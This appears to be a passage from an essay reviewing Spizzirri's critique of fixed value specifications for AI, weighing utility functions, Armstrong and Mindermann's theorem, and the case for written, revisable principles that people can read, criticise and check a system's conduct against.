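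One step of this argument is a matter of logic. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and of two different numbers one is always larger, so no utility function can represent two outcomes as truly incomparable. Berlin's claim that such outcomes exist is a philosophical thesis, and a critic could say that the comparisons are merely difficult. The claim about changing meanings is a prediction about language and society. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about what a person wants, which is a fact, so it would be true even if facts about wants did imply what one ought to do. The theorem therefore only resembles Hume's gap, although they present it as an instance of it.

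Unlike those who argue from Gödel's theorem, Spizzirri doesn't claim to prove impossibility. He says that an unknown method might avoid all three difficulties, and that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. In his view, the trap is closing specifications to revision, not using them. He doesn't think regular retraining is enough, since it replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". He wants systems whose values keep developing through their dealings with people, though he leaves open whether anyone can build them.

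If this alternative lets all of a system's values and concepts change through interaction, people need a standard for judging whether they are getting better or worse. Written principles can provide one, because people can read them, object to them and compare the system's conduct with them. Principles that stay fixed between revisions can still be useful, as laws are between amendments.

Principles in ordinary language also avoid some of the problems of formal goals. A rule against harming patients doesn't need to define "patient", because it can rely on how people use the word, including how they use it later. An open-ended rule of induction similarly applies to words that nobody has learned yet. A rule that explanations must be honest as well as clear would have covered the case of transparency in advance.

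Spizzirri objects that "be helpful" and "be harmless" state a conflict without resolving it. That is true of the two principles alone, but a specification can include a third that says which takes priority, or when to ask a person. He would call such a ranking arbitrary. It is a choice and not a deduction, but people can criticize a written choice more easily than one hidden in a network's weights. The text still can't make the system follow it. A hospital that wants to know whether its system's goal refers to patients or to their records has to look at what the system does when the records don't match the patients' condition.
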